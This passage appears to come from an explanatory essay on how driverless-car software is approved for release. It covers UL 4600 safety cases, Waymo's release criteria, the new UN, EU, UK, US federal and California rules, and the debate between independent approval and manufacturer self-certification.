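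UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases of autonomous products, and Koopman was its main early author. It lists many hazards, design issues and common mistakes that the safety case has to address, and calls for an assessment by people independent of the development team. It sets no required mileage or pass mark for driving. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when an assumption in the safety case no longer holds. One indicator could be how often a car loses track of a pedestrian in rain. The lists help a team remember known problems, but a company can follow the standard carefully and still miss a hazard that isn't on them.

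### A company's release decision

Waymo's published criteria for approving a new software release include cybersecurity, monitoring in service, compliance with traffic rules, the collision risk that simulation predicts, and how often the cars obstruct traffic. In its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares the software with its model of an attentive human driver.

A release has to be acceptable on several of these measures at once because they can conflict. Keeping a car from obstructing traffic can endanger someone outside it, as in the Cruise dragging and the school-bus violations.

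Outsiders can read the criteria but not the pass marks or the results for each release. The August 2025 version that started driving past stopped school buses presumably went through the company's approval process. Either no test contained the conflict between the two features, or the reviewers didn't recognise its importance. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and each problem would call for different improvements.

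### Rules at the end of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) projected that they would enter into force in about a month. The official United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July sets a longer timetable for the binding version, Regulation No. 185. Parties to the 1958 vehicle agreement have six months to object, and the regulation can't become law if more than a fifth do, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

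A manufacturer will have to show that its automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It will need results from simulation, tracks and roads, as well as a safety case and a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk. An approval authority reviews these before the vehicle goes on sale. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles in service and report significant safety events.

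Authorities will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. For unanticipated circumstances, the rules have to rely on the management system, the fallback and the monitoring. The rules are still vague about remote help. According to an April 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. British officials have since suggested defining remote assistance and remote driving separately, and perhaps setting requirements for what a car does when expected help doesn't arrive. They also found that the regulation contains no specific assessment for some of its requirements.

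The European Union already has its own approval rule for fully automated vehicles. Because these systems are so complex, the rule (published on EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to supplement performance tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. It also sets criteria for judging results from virtual tests.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. The government authorises a vehicle only if a reputable, financially sound and competent company takes legal responsibility for how it drives. A service with nobody in charge inside the vehicle also needs a licensed operator. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, and makes it a crime to withhold safety information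 or give false information about safety. Much of this depends on later regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal standards for features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. There is no federal approval for driving ability, so a company can add an automated driving system to a compliant car without a federal finding that the system drives safely. A vehicle that doesn't comply, perhaps because it has no manual controls, needs an exemption. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) explains that a manufacturer can sell up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year if it shows that they are as safe as compliant ones and that the exemption serves the public interest. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox, a robotaxi company, the first exemption for a passenger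 vehicle without manual controls, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

A company can therefore trigger a federal safety review by removing a car's steering wheel, but not by removing only the driver. NHTSA is working on performance standards for automated driving, and its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year, $5 million project to support them. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, and will take comments until at least July 2027. The UN's parallel global technical regulation doesn't automatically take effect in the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start its own process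 for adopting all or part of the regulation, or to tell the UN forum why it can't.

California requires much more. Under rules that the state approved in April 2026 and is phasing in, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial service. The minimum for each testing phase is 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. A fleet with the human injury-crash rate that Waymo uses as its benchmark would have an 83 per cent chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The required mileage can therefore expose a very bad system but can't show that a system is as safe as a human driver.

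For that, the state relies on a description of the safety case, which must cover AI safety, cybersecurity and operations as well as the vehicle. The DMV decided against requiring all the underlying evidence, which it said may be highly technical and voluminous. It may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. It also recognises that no single overarching safety standard exists, so companies must explain which standards they used. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that remote staff who drive a car need a dedicated permit, while those who only assist it need an ordinary driver's licence. The school-bus case makes it doubtful that assisting is less safety-critical than driving remotely.

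### Independent approval or self-certification

The main argument for independent approval is that a company has the same conflict of interest over a release as over road testing. A safety case depends on someone looking hard for objections, and an outside reviewer has less reason to stop looking early. Approval also comes before the first injury, whereas a recall usually follows a failure on the road. A regulator that can ask for evidence in advance doesn't have to reconstruct the company's reasoning from news reports and redacted crash narratives.

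Supporters of self-certification reply that the regulator would have to approve something nobody knows how to measure. American vehicle standards must be objective, which in practice means that different people can run the same test and get the same result. Driving in traffic is hard to test this way, and a premature standard might reward cars for passing a fixed set of scenarios. The company also knows its system far better than the regulator does. If approval delays a system that is safer than human drivers, people will be injured in the meantime. Even without prior approval, NHTSA can investigate American manufacturers and seek recalls, and injured people can sue.

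The lack of an objective test is a good reason not to rely on a government driving exam, but it is an equally good reason not to rely on a company's private judgement. If the decision has to depend on judgement, that is a reason to include someone without a financial interest in the outcome. Concern about delay is more persuasive for a system with strong evidence behind it, such as Waymo's record on city streets, than for a newcomer with few driverless miles. A regulator can allow for this by approving a small fleet in an easy ODD on modest evidence and requiring more evidence before the fleet expands.

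Approval can also create false confidence. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but cautioned against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology. A reviewer who sees only a summary of the safety case may add little beyond official approval.

Software updates are the hardest practical problem for independent approval. If a company changes its software every few weeks, a regulator that examines each version in depth will either delay urgent fixes or fall behind. End-to-end systems are harder to examine, and Japan has asked the UN group to consider their limited transparency and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities regulate how a manufacturer manages its data, training, tests and changes, so that they wouldn't have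 to approve every new model. This would be quicker, but the authority would depend on the manufacturer to report when the process had failed, and Cruise's first reports after its crash in San Francisco left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.
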